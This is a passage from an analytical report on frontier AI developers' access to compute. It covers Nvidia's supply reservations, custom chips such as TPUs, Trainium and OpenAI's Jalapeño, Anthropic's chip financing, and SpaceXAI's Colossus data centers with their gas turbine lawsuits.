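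Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Department of Justice was investigating whether Nvidia made it harder to switch to other suppliers and penalized buyers that didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever is best for them. It also said it had not received a subpoena. In a separate inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, China's market regulator said in September 2025 that its preliminary investigation had found a breach of the country's antimonopoly law. Nvidia said it complied with the law.

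Nvidia doesn't seem to strictly punish its largest customers for competing with it. Google and Amazon make the best-known rival chips, yet both remain among its biggest buyers. Nvidia may depend too much on their orders to risk alienating them. It could more easily threaten a neocloud, which has fewer alternatives and may owe its financing to Nvidia.

Any penalty would also affect developers differently. DeepMind has little to lose because it runs mainly on Google's chips, while Meta's lab and SpaceXAI have much more to lose because they get most of their chips from Nvidia. OpenAI is designing its own chip but still needs large numbers of Nvidia's, so it would be vulnerable if Nvidia penalized it for that project. Nvidia's generous support for OpenAI's Ohio campus suggests that it has so far preferred to keep OpenAI's business by helping it.

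### Buying up supply years ahead

Nvidia can also affect developers that use other companies' chips by reserving the memory, substrates and packaging that all chip designers need. Its supply commitments, which are purchases and capacity it has promised to pay for, have grown much faster than its sales:

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue in that quarter | Commitments as a multiple of quarterly revenue |
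|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

In one year Nvidia's revenue doubled and its supply commitments rose almost eightfold. Fortune (2026) gives the first two commitment figures, GfxSpeak gives the one for July, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the latest.

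Press reports also give larger totals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchases effectively deny its rivals enough production capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. The $530 billion appears to include support for customers and purchases from suppliers. Shilov puts Nvidia's commitments to both groups at $540 billion after the October quarter, so about $150 billion of that was not for supply.

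The same article, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in a single quarter, mostly for memory. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's totals, which rose by $184 billion over the two quarters to July and by $111 billion in the quarter after that. Even these smaller increases are exceptionally large, and memory could still account for most of them.

Nvidia may need all the supply it has reserved. If its revenue grows by 75% from the $411 billion that analysts expected for the current fiscal year, it will reach about $720 billion in the next. At a gross margin of 71 to 72%, the goods sold would cost Nvidia about $205 billion. Its commitments of $390 billion would cover nearly two years of production at that rate, and some of the agreements run to the end of the decade. If Nvidia only wanted to keep supplies from its rivals, it would have to pay for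 a great deal that it couldn't use.

The effect on rival chip designers depends on whether Nvidia reserves existing capacity or pays for new capacity. Suppose a substrate maker can produce 100 units a month and sells half of them to Nvidia. If Nvidia reserves 20 more, its rivals' supply falls from 50 to 30. If Nvidia instead pays for a new production line that makes 50 units a month, its own supply doubles and its rivals still get 50. The rivals fall behind Nvidia in both cases, but they make fewer chips than before only in the first.

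Several of Nvidia's recent agreements are for new capacity. According to Nvidia, the Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should start in the second half of 2027, with the additional capacity due by the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia also has substrate agreements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and is working with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL to expand. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers that also cover chip testing and optical connections, with the added supply arriving in 2027 and 2028.

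Debora Shoquist, who runs Nvidia's operations, called the supply chain "a strategic advantage" and said the agreements expand capacity to deliver what customers need. New factories raise the world's output of AI chips, but if Nvidia has exclusive use of them, Google and Amazon have to finance their own. New lines also compete with other projects for machines, trained staff and materials, which may slow a rival's expansion.

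Memory is closer to zero-sum. HBM for 2027 is already sold out, so whatever Nvidia secured for that year was unavailable to designers of custom chips. The strategy is also risky for Nvidia, which has to pay for much of this supply even if demand weakens. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable before he resigned.

Makers of custom chips have continued to expand so far, as shown by Google's large TPU shipments in 2026 and Anthropic's rapid growth in 2025. But in October 2025, Nvidia's supply commitments were still less than one quarter's revenue. Most of its reservations date from 2026 and will affect the chips that reach data centers in 2027 and 2028. If those reservations leave Nvidia's rivals short of supply, DeepMind would have the most to lose, while Anthropic could move some of its work to Nvidia's chips.

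## Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and other custom chips

Custom chips let a developer avoid depending on Nvidia's allocation decisions and paying its profit margin. The two main families are Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. DeepMind runs mostly on TPUs, while Anthropic uses both kinds alongside Nvidia's GPUs. But Google and Amazon rely on largely the same suppliers as Nvidia for wafers, packaging and memory, so using custom chips avoids only some of the shared bottlenecks.

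### How the chips differ from a GPU

Training or running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU spreads this work over many small processors that can run almost any program. These processors fetch data through several layers of temporary storage, which takes time and energy. Programmers hide the delay by giving the chip enough other work in the meantime.

TPUs and Trainium chips do most of their arithmetic in a systolic array, a large grid of very simple units:

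1. The chip loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid, one per unit.
2. Input numbers flow in from one side.
3. Each unit multiplies the number it receives by its own parameter, adds the product to a running total and passes the results to its neighbors.
4. The finished totals come out at the edge of the grid, and the chip moves on to the next block.

The numbers travel only a short distance at each step, so the chip uses less energy to move data and needs less control circuitry. But the grid works well only when it is full. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) notes that TPUs and Trainium chips can lose efficiency when a batch of requests is small or a model's dimensions don't divide evenly into the grid. For example, if a grid is 256 units wide and a layer of the model is 300 wide, the chip needs two passes and the second uses only 44 columns. Over the two passes, an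 average of 59% of the grid is used. A developer that knows it will use these chips can choose model dimensions that fit the grid.

Custom chips aren't always more power-efficient than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, a megawatt could run Google TPUs with the computing power of about 1,009 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 945 for a typical mix of Nvidia chips and 754 for Amazon's Trainium2. A site with Trainium2 therefore needed about 25% more electricity than one with Nvidia chips for the same rated compute.

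### Moving work from one chip to another

Programmers wrote most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A developer that also wants to use TPUs or Trainium chips has four main jobs:

1. **Rewriting kernels.** These are the small programs that do the heaviest calculations. Their speed depends on exactly where data sits on the chip and when it moves, so each type of chip needs its own.
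2. **Dividing the model again.** Chips differ in how much memory they have and how they connect to one another, so the best way to split a model across them differs too.
3. **Checking the results.** Chips can round numbers differently, and small errors can add up during training or change a model's answers.
4. **Scheduling.** Software has to send each job to chips that run it well, without leaving the others idle.

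Drawing on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company built its own software layer to distribute work among Trainium chips, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. This took years and a large investment. Anthropic says the variety lets it run each workload on the chips that suit it best. It also makes the company less dependent on any one supplier, because it can move some work when one type of chip is late or expensive.

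AI is making it much easier to adapt models to new chips. When OpenAI tested DeepSeek's R1 model on its own new chip, OpenAI had no kernels for the type of attention that R1 uses. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's coding system, Codex, wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. The team also went from running a model on 8 chips to running one on 32 within eight days. If other developers can do the same, Nvidia's software will do less to keep customers from leaving, and Anthropic's years of experience with several kinds of chip will give it less of an advantage.

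### What Google saves with TPUs

At the end of 2025, Google owned roughly 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. The Nvidia figure is consistent with Google's estimated share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by then, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership puts Google's share of Nvidia's data center sales at about 9% in 2025 and slightly less before that.

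Most of the saving from a custom chip comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges $40,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to make. If a custom chip costs the same to make and a design partner takes a 50% margin, the buyer pays $20,000. Suppose the server, network and building add $30,000 per chip in both cases. The total then falls from $70,000 to $50,000, a saving of 29%. The buyer also has to pay for the design, which might cost $500 million. That adds $5,000 per chip if it buys 100,000 chips, but only $500 if it buys a million.

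Google's spending suggests that its chips are cheap, though a comparison with Nvidia's revenue greatly exaggerates the saving. Epoch AI puts Google's TPU purchases at $12 billion to $13 billion in 2025. If two-thirds of its TPU compute was less than a year old, as was true of the world's stock of AI chips, Google paid about $5,000 per H100e. On the same assumption, Nvidia's data center revenue of around $200 billion works out at about $23,000 per H100e. But Nvidia's revenue includes networking, general-purpose processors and complete cabinets, which Google pays for separately. Epoch AI thinks Google's total spending on TPU data centers was several times what it spent on the chips.

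Broadcom, an American chip company, helped Google develop the TPU. In April 2026 Google extended the partnership to 2031, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). Broadcom also turned OpenAI's design into a chip that a factory can make, and supplies the networking. A developer that switches from Nvidia to a custom chip may therefore have to compete with Google and Anthropic for Broadcom's capacity.

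Even Google doesn't seem to get all the TPUs it wants. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst's claim that a TPU shortage forced Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia GPUs. Many of Google's cloud customers prefer Nvidia chips, which gives it another reason to buy them.

### How TPUs reach Anthropic

Anthropic has long rented TPUs through Google's cloud, and in 2026 it also arranged to lease chips from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts, which were published with the prospectus. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent. The debt normally accrues 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

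Investment firms are also financing TPUs for Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion, arranged by Apollo and Blackstone, in which a company set up for the purpose buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Part of this deal may overlap with the Broadcom arrangement. Both kinds of deal let Anthropic use large numbers of chips before it has the cash to buy them, much as Nvidia's credit support does for OpenAI.

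### Project Rainier and Anthropic's fleet

Project Rainier is Amazon's program to build data centers for Anthropic that run on Trainium chips. Its main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 Nvidia H100s. The computing equipment there could draw more than 600 megawatts.

That campus accounted for about 40% of Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100e. Trainium2 chips at all sites used roughly half of Anthropic's power but supplied only about 45% of its compute, or 540,000 H100e, because they deliver less compute per watt than its other chips. When Epoch AI raised Trainium2's assumed share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80%, its estimate of the company's total compute fell by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

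Amazon also depended on Anthropic. It had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Anthropic probably used about 58% of that capacity. If Anthropic had left, Amazon would have needed new users for most of its Trainium2 chips, and few other developers had software ready for them. This probably gave Anthropic more influence over Amazon than a customer usually has over Nvidia.

### The 2026 contracts and what has arrived

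Anthropic signed much larger contracts for custom chips in April 2026. Augment describes the Amazon deal, and the investment site inter.capital gives the size and dates of the deal with Google and Broadcom. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions* describes a later agreement with AMD, which sells its GPUs to many customers.

| Supplier | Capacity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, using Trainium chips | More than $100 billion over ten years |
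| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs | 2027 to 2031 |
| AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 GPUs | From 2027 |

At the efficiency of Google's 2025 fleet, 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs would provide about 3.5 million H100e, nearly as much TPU compute as Google owned at the end of that year. Newer chips will provide more per watt. Amazon's 5 gigawatts would provide about 3.8 million H100e if it used only Trainium2, and considerably more with newer generations.

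Anthropic has promised to pay for much of its future computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives, so these figures cover future capacity, not compute already running.

Little of the new capacity had arrived by late 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that Amazon aimed to have 1 gigawatt of Trainium running for Anthropic during the year, but the TPUs in the new agreement aren't due before 2027. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

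Cape Fear Advisors calculates from the amended prospectus that about $45.8 billion of Anthropic's long-term committed spending will fall due in the year to September 2027, roughly 8% of the $542 billion to $567 billion it has committed in total. Further arrangements worth $213.8 billion depend on suppliers obtaining money, buildings or approvals, or allow one side to cancel. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. To cover the gap, it has rented Nvidia chips from SpaceX on shorter terms.

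### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño for inference (running a finished model for users). OpenAI (2026) announced it in June, with Broadcom preparing the design for manufacture and Celestica supplying the boards and racks. Work began in mid-2024. The finished design went to the factory about 16 months after the first team members were hired, which is very fast for a new chip.

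Jalapeño compares well with Nvidia's Rubin. Shan and colleagues give these figures for an improved version of Jalapeño and for one of the two processor dies in a Rubin GPU:

| | Jalapeño | One Rubin die |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 4-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second | 13,400 | 17,500 |
| Maximum power | 700 watts | 900 to 1,150 watts |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 3-nanometer | TSMC 3-nanometer |
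| Memory | HBM4 | HBM4 |

In tests with open models, Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than Rubin and about the same amount per dollar. Rubin used a technique that can cut the cost of each word by a factor of three to five, and Jalapeño didn't yet use it. But OpenAI supplied the results, and Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory without running the full set themselves. The tests also used single requests of moderate length, which are easier to handle than the long, many-step tasks of AI agents.

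OpenAI originally planned to deploy its first Jalapeño chips at the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output coming at the end of the year. A person familiar with the project gave a similar date for large shipments, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026). Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*, so OpenAI won't control all of the supply. The chip can't noticeably change OpenAI's position before 2028.

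In December 2026, OpenAI was still negotiating sites for its Jalapeño chips. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* describes talks with SB Energy, which SoftBank majority-owns, about a data center with about 300 megawatts of the chips. A pair of racks holding 128 chips and their host processors needs about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would run at most 240,000 chips. If the chip's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, as is common, that many chips would add about 800,000 H100e, nearly half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

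The financing looks expensive. Sina Finance reports that SB Energy and its lenders were discussing an interest rate in the high teens, although another source said they had not settled the rate. On $5 billion of debt, 18% interest would cost $900 million a year, twice as much as 9%. Nvidia uses its credit to back projects that will use its systems, so higher borrowing costs may offset some of what a developer saves by choosing its own chip.

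Even so, Jalapeño could help OpenAI's research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, mostly on Nvidia GPUs, which can also train models. Each Jalapeño chip that takes over some of this work frees GPUs for research.

OpenAI has also arranged to use chips from Amazon, AMD and Cerebras, a maker of very large AI processors. Its February 2026 agreement with Amazon gives it access to Trainium, so it competes with Anthropic for the chips Anthropic relies on most.

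### Chips at Meta and Anthropic

Money alone doesn't produce a successful chip. Meta and Microsoft started designing AI chips well before OpenAI, but Shan and colleagues say that neither program has succeeded so far. Meta's lab therefore still depends mainly on Nvidia, even though Meta has ample money and very large internal demand for AI chips.

Anthropic's own chip is at a much earlier stage than OpenAI's. In April 2026 the company was considering designing one because AI chips were scarce, but it had no dedicated team and had not ruled out only buying chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explores Custom AI Chip Development*. By July it was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing but was still deciding what the chip should do, according to reporting relayed in TrendForce's *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes Custom AI Chip* (2026).

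A later report, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026), cites unnamed sources who said Samsung had won the foundry contract. Another, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026), describes an inference chip that Anthropic is designing with a partner. OpenAI will have taken about three and a half years to go from the first steps on its own chip to large shipments. If Anthropic takes as long, its chip will ship in large numbers around the end of 2029.

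### The bottlenecks that remain

Most custom chips use the same scarce inputs as Nvidia's:

| Chip | Who makes the processor | Needs HBM? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | TSMC | Yes |
| Google TPUs | TSMC | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium | TSMC | Yes |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | TSMC | Yes |
| Anthropic's possible chip | Samsung, according to reports | Probably |
| Cerebras processors | TSMC | No |

The designer of a custom chip has its own place in TSMC's queue, which can help a developer if TSMC gives the designer more capacity than Nvidia would have given the developer. But custom chips don't add to the world's supply of wafers, and they can slightly reduce the compute those wafers yield. A Jalapeño die is about the same size as a Rubin die but has only 77% of its rated 4-bit speed, so if OpenAI moved wafers from Rubin to Jalapeño, they would yield less rated compute. OpenAI might still benefit, because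 Jalapeño uses less power and electricity limits how many chips OpenAI can run.

A developer that wanted to avoid TSMC would need another manufacturer that can make advanced processors in large numbers with few defects. It would also have to redesign its chip, because a design for one company's process doesn't work on another's. Samsung is the main candidate, and its talks with Anthropic covered both its 2-nanometer process and packaging. Samsung also makes HBM, so it could in principle supply the whole chip. But its HBM for 2027 is already sold out, so Anthropic would still have to compete for memory.

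Cerebras avoids HBM by making processors the size of a whole wafer and keeping the model's parameters in memory on the processor. This memory is extremely fast, but it takes up much more silicon per bit than HBM, so a large model needs many wafers. The design suits customers who will pay for very quick answers, but it would be a costly way to replace most of a developer's GPUs, and it increases the need for TSMC's wafers.

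No frontier developer is close to running most of its work on chips that need neither TSMC nor HBM. The Samsung plan could make part of Anthropic's fleet independent of TSMC by about 2030, and Cerebras already offers OpenAI some inference without HBM. For the next few years, developers can choose among chip designers much more easily than among factories or memory makers.

### Whether custom chips evened out the developers' positions

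Custom chips helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI in 2025. Without its Trainium2 chips, Anthropic would have had an estimated total of about 650,000 H100e, nearly the same as SpaceXAI, and OpenAI would have had 2.7 times as much compute as Anthropic instead of 1.46 times. Anthropic would probably have replaced some of the missing chips with Nvidia's, so this calculation overstates the effect. But a packaging shortage limited how many GPUs Nvidia could make that year, so Anthropic might not have been able to replace them all.

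Google's position is harder to judge because it supplies Anthropic, competes with it and owns part of it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Google accounts for 44% of Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three cloud companies, so a delay at Google would be hard to make up elsewhere.

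Google has so far supplied its rival Anthropic on a very large scale, and it has financial reasons to continue. It earns money from the capacity, gains as an investor when Anthropic grows, and can spread the cost of designing TPUs over more chips. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. Amazon ties its funding partly to the capacity Anthropic takes. Both companies therefore benefit when Anthropic gets more chips, unless they need those chips more for their own models.

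Google's chips had not given DeepMind a clear lead over OpenAI by the end of 2025, despite their lower cost, because Google also needed them for its cloud business and other products. But another tenth of Google's running compute, about 340,000 H100e, would have put DeepMind ahead. Google can shift compute to DeepMind without asking a supplier, although customer contracts limit how much. No other frontier developer belongs to a company that controls so large a supply of its own chips.

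Custom chips narrowed the gap in 2025 because Anthropic, which gained the most from them, was behind OpenAI. They may not do so in 2027. Forecasts already put Anthropic's power capacity close to OpenAI's at the end of 2026. Anthropic's large TPU deliveries are due to start in 2027, while most of OpenAI's own chips won't arrive until the end of that year. If Anthropic catches up before then, its access to Google's and Amazon's chips could put it ahead. Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, which have no comparable alternative to Nvidia, would fall further behind.

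## Power and construction: the Colossus data centers

A developer that has secured its chips still needs a building with enough power and cooling to run them. SpaceXAI has built such sites unusually fast. Its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, was running 100,000 Nvidia chips a little over four months after construction began. Colossus 2, which is nearby, reached about 1.1 million H100e less than 16 months after crews started clearing land. Yet SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five frontier developers at the end of 2025.

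### Between delivery and operation

A data center gets its electricity from the grid, through a substation that lowers the voltage, or from its own generators. It also needs chillers or cooling towers to remove heat. Workers have to install the racks and connect the network, and regulators may have to approve the construction and the generators. When Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate opening dates for American data centers, it normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished. If the power or cooling equipment isn't in place by then, it assumes a later opening.

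A data center can't open until the last construction job is finished, and construction can also idle chips that are already installed. In September 2025, Colossus 1 was replacing its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and its third substation looked finished but had no visible connection to the building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site's working compute fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e and did not recover until about November. SpaceXAI owned the same chips throughout but could use only about three-quarters of them during those weeks.

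### Colossus 1: gas first, grid later

SpaceXAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis on April 24, 2024. By September 2 it had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s running, and by mid-February 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the closely related H200s. It added 30,000 chips of the newer Blackwell generation in July 2025.

Utilities had indicated that a grid connection for the first chips would take years, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks power projects. SpaceXAI brought in gas generators on trailers instead. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, and the company had asked for 150 more. It had a permit for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. As the new substations came into use, the company removed all but 12 of the turbines.

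The choice of chips also helped. The 200,000 chips running by February 2025 were all from the older Hopper generation, so the overheating that was then delaying Nvidia's first Blackwell cabinets did not affect them. Any developer waiting for those cabinets had the same problem, wherever it was building, but developers using Google's or Amazon's chips did not.

### Colossus 2 and its power plant across the state line

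Land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025, next to a warehouse-sized building built in 2023. By then many people in Memphis opposed more gas turbines, and in May the local chamber of commerce said no more would be installed in the city. xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about 6 miles from the data center, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Power lines carry the electricity across the state border.

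Mississippi's environmental regulator agreed on July 29, 2025 that trailer-mounted turbines needed no air permit if each stayed for 12 months or less. The first three arrived on August 1. An inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, a 2026 settlement with the company, gives the date and expected output of every turbine. The table combines it with the estimates of running compute in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*:

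| Date | Running compute (H100e) | Power for computing equipment | Temporary turbines on site | Expected turbine output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 18 | 364 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 37 | 805 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 60 | 1,432 MW |

At each date the turbines could produce 1.5 to 1.6 times as much power as the computing equipment needed. The extra capacity presumably ran the cooling and made up for turbines down for maintenance.

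The first cluster of about 110,000 chips was working less than three months after the regulator's letter. The company needed about seven months to get an air permit for 41 permanent turbines. The state issued the permit in March 2026, and the company had installed none of the turbines by mid-May. If it had waited for those turbines, the first cluster would have started at least seven months later.

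Epoch AI bases its dates on the company's stock market filing and checks them against the cooling equipment and turbines visible from above. Its power estimates from cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two in either direction, although the error was below a factor of 1.5 wherever other evidence was available. Announcements are less reliable. In early 2026 Elon Musk said Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, when satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

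### Lawsuits over the turbines

The Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued the company under the Clean Air Act for running at least 27 turbines without permits. It estimated that the turbines could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Residents filed a proposed class action over the noise, as reported in Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

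The air pollution case depends on whether a turbine on a trailer counts as "mobile". Mississippi's regulator said it did. According to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, the NAACP's lawyers replied that the "mobile" exemption is meant for much smaller engines, and that federal law treats a turbine as stationary if it can't propel itself, even when it sits on a vehicle. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had also ruled that such turbines need permits, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a case page from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

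In mid-May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. The company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. In June the US Justice Department intervened on the company's side, help that few builders could expect. It argued that the lawsuit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security.

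In October 2026 Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to stop the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, and then xAI's own motion to dismiss it, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

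Even the largest possible fine would probably cost less than waiting. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate daily violation, the maximum fine would be about $100 million a month. At $1.95 an hour per H100e, roughly what Anthropic was paying a year earlier, the compute running at Colossus 2 at the end of 2025 would rent for about $390 million a month. A court order to switch off the turbines would be far more damaging, because Colossus 2 had no grid power in mid-2026 and held about 80% of the compute at the two Memphis sites.

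The company took a similar risk with construction permits. In July 2026, inspectors found that it had started work on about 30 acres in Southaven, partly for a planned $20 billion data center, without the required water pollution permits. The company told investors the fines could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). That is about 0.03% of the data center's planned cost.

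### The deadline for the temporary turbines

By mid-July 2026 the company had 69 temporary turbines in Southaven, with an expected output of about 1,700 megawatts. In the settlement, it agreed to add no more and to retire them all by July 2027. Mississippi let 13 of them stay past their original 12 months, until the end of 2026, because supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines.

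The inventory shows how much permanent power the site will need, and when:

| After | Temporary output still allowed |
|---|---|
| August 28, 2026 | 1,429 MW |
| December 31, 2026 | 1,197 MW |
| May 8, 2027 | 315 MW |
| July 14, 2027 | None |

Colossus 2's 41 permanent turbines will produce about 1,200 megawatts. If the site needs 1.5 times the power its computing equipment uses, its mid-2026 load requires about 1,420 megawatts. It would need another 200 megawatts or more of permanent power by January 2027, or would have to run with less in reserve. Epoch AI expects the computing equipment alone to need 1,531 megawatts by early 2027, more than the permanent turbines can supply once the temporary ones are gone. The company has ordered five much larger turbines, with a combined 1,900 megawatts, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan.

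The permanent plant has so far survived legal challenge. The state's permit board upheld its approval of the 41 turbines in November 2026 after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). Temporary gas power gave SpaceXAI its compute early, but it also created a deadline for the permanent supply, which depends on equipment makers and courts.

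### A slower site in Texas

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a more conventional project. Crusoe began building it in June 2024, and Oracle runs the site for OpenAI. In March 2025, Crusoe said it expected the first two buildings, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity, to have power in the first half of that year, and the full 1.2-gigawatt campus to have power in mid-2026.

SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* calculates that SpaceXAI built in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Counting 15 months from June 2024, the first stage in Abilene finished in September 2025, about a quarter late. Crusoe had to put up new buildings while SpaceXAI started with an existing one, so part of the difference is unrelated to electricity.

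Abilene came closer to its second target. In a July 2026 ranking, Epoch AI estimated that the site's computing equipment could draw 824 megawatts. With cooling and other loads included, this suggests that most of the 1.2-gigawatt campus was working. The same ranking put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, but Epoch AI's August estimate is 946. Even on the lower figure, Colossus 2 had passed Abilene, though it started eight months later.

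### Grid queues, turbine shortages and local opposition

SpaceXAI's methods appeal to other builders because the usual alternative, waiting for a grid connection, is so slow. Cleanview puts the wait at more than five years in Virginia and across PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. A developer whose cloud supplier joined the queue in 2021 can get power in 2026, but one that didn't plan ahead can't get the same amount. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that in April 2026 several frontier labs worried they had spent too little on compute, in some cases because they had failed to secure energy, chips or data center leases in time.

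On-site generation avoids the queue but requires turbines, which are also scarce. One rental company, Solaris, has committed about 1,140 megawatts to SpaceXAI, or two-thirds of its order book. SpaceX, the parent company, agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. It had already ordered other turbines worth $925 million for delivery through 2029. These deals leave fewer turbines for other builders, much as one chip designer's memory contracts leave less for its rivals.

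But turbine buyers have more alternatives than memory buyers. The 69 machines in Southaven were 34 of GE's TM2500 model, 21 from Mitsubishi and 14 from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar company. Some of the GE machines were four generations older than others. An old turbine from another maker still produces usable electricity, whereas an AI chip designed for the latest HBM can't use an older type of memory. Builders can also buy a disused power plant, as SpaceXAI did, add batteries, or look for a region with spare grid capacity.

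They can afford to pay much more for these alternatives. The $2 billion turbine purchase was less than 6% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 had cost by June 2026. Even if turbine prices doubled, a similar site would cost only a few percent more. A turbine shortage therefore mainly gives an advantage to builders who ordered early or will pay more, rather than holding all builders back.

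Local opposition varies even more from place to place. Memphis resisted the turbines, which went to a town just over the border. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that voters across the United States rejected data center projects and initiatives in November 2026. Musk had announced the two Southaven sites a week before the votes. Using grid power doesn't avoid such disputes. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy has backed away from promises that its customers would not pay for the power infrastructure behind Meta's very large data center.

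Federal policy has favored companies that supply their own electricity. At a White House event in March 2026, technology companies committed to paying for the power their data centers use, and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised 1.2 gigawatts for Colossus 2. Mississippi approved the permanent turbines a week later, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The October ruling makes it harder for builders elsewhere to copy the earlier use of temporary turbines, because they can no longer assume that mounting turbines on trailers exempts them from federal air rules.

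### Why the fastest builder had the least compute

At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the least compute of the developers, little more than a third of OpenAI's. It should have been near the top if power and construction were the main difference between them.

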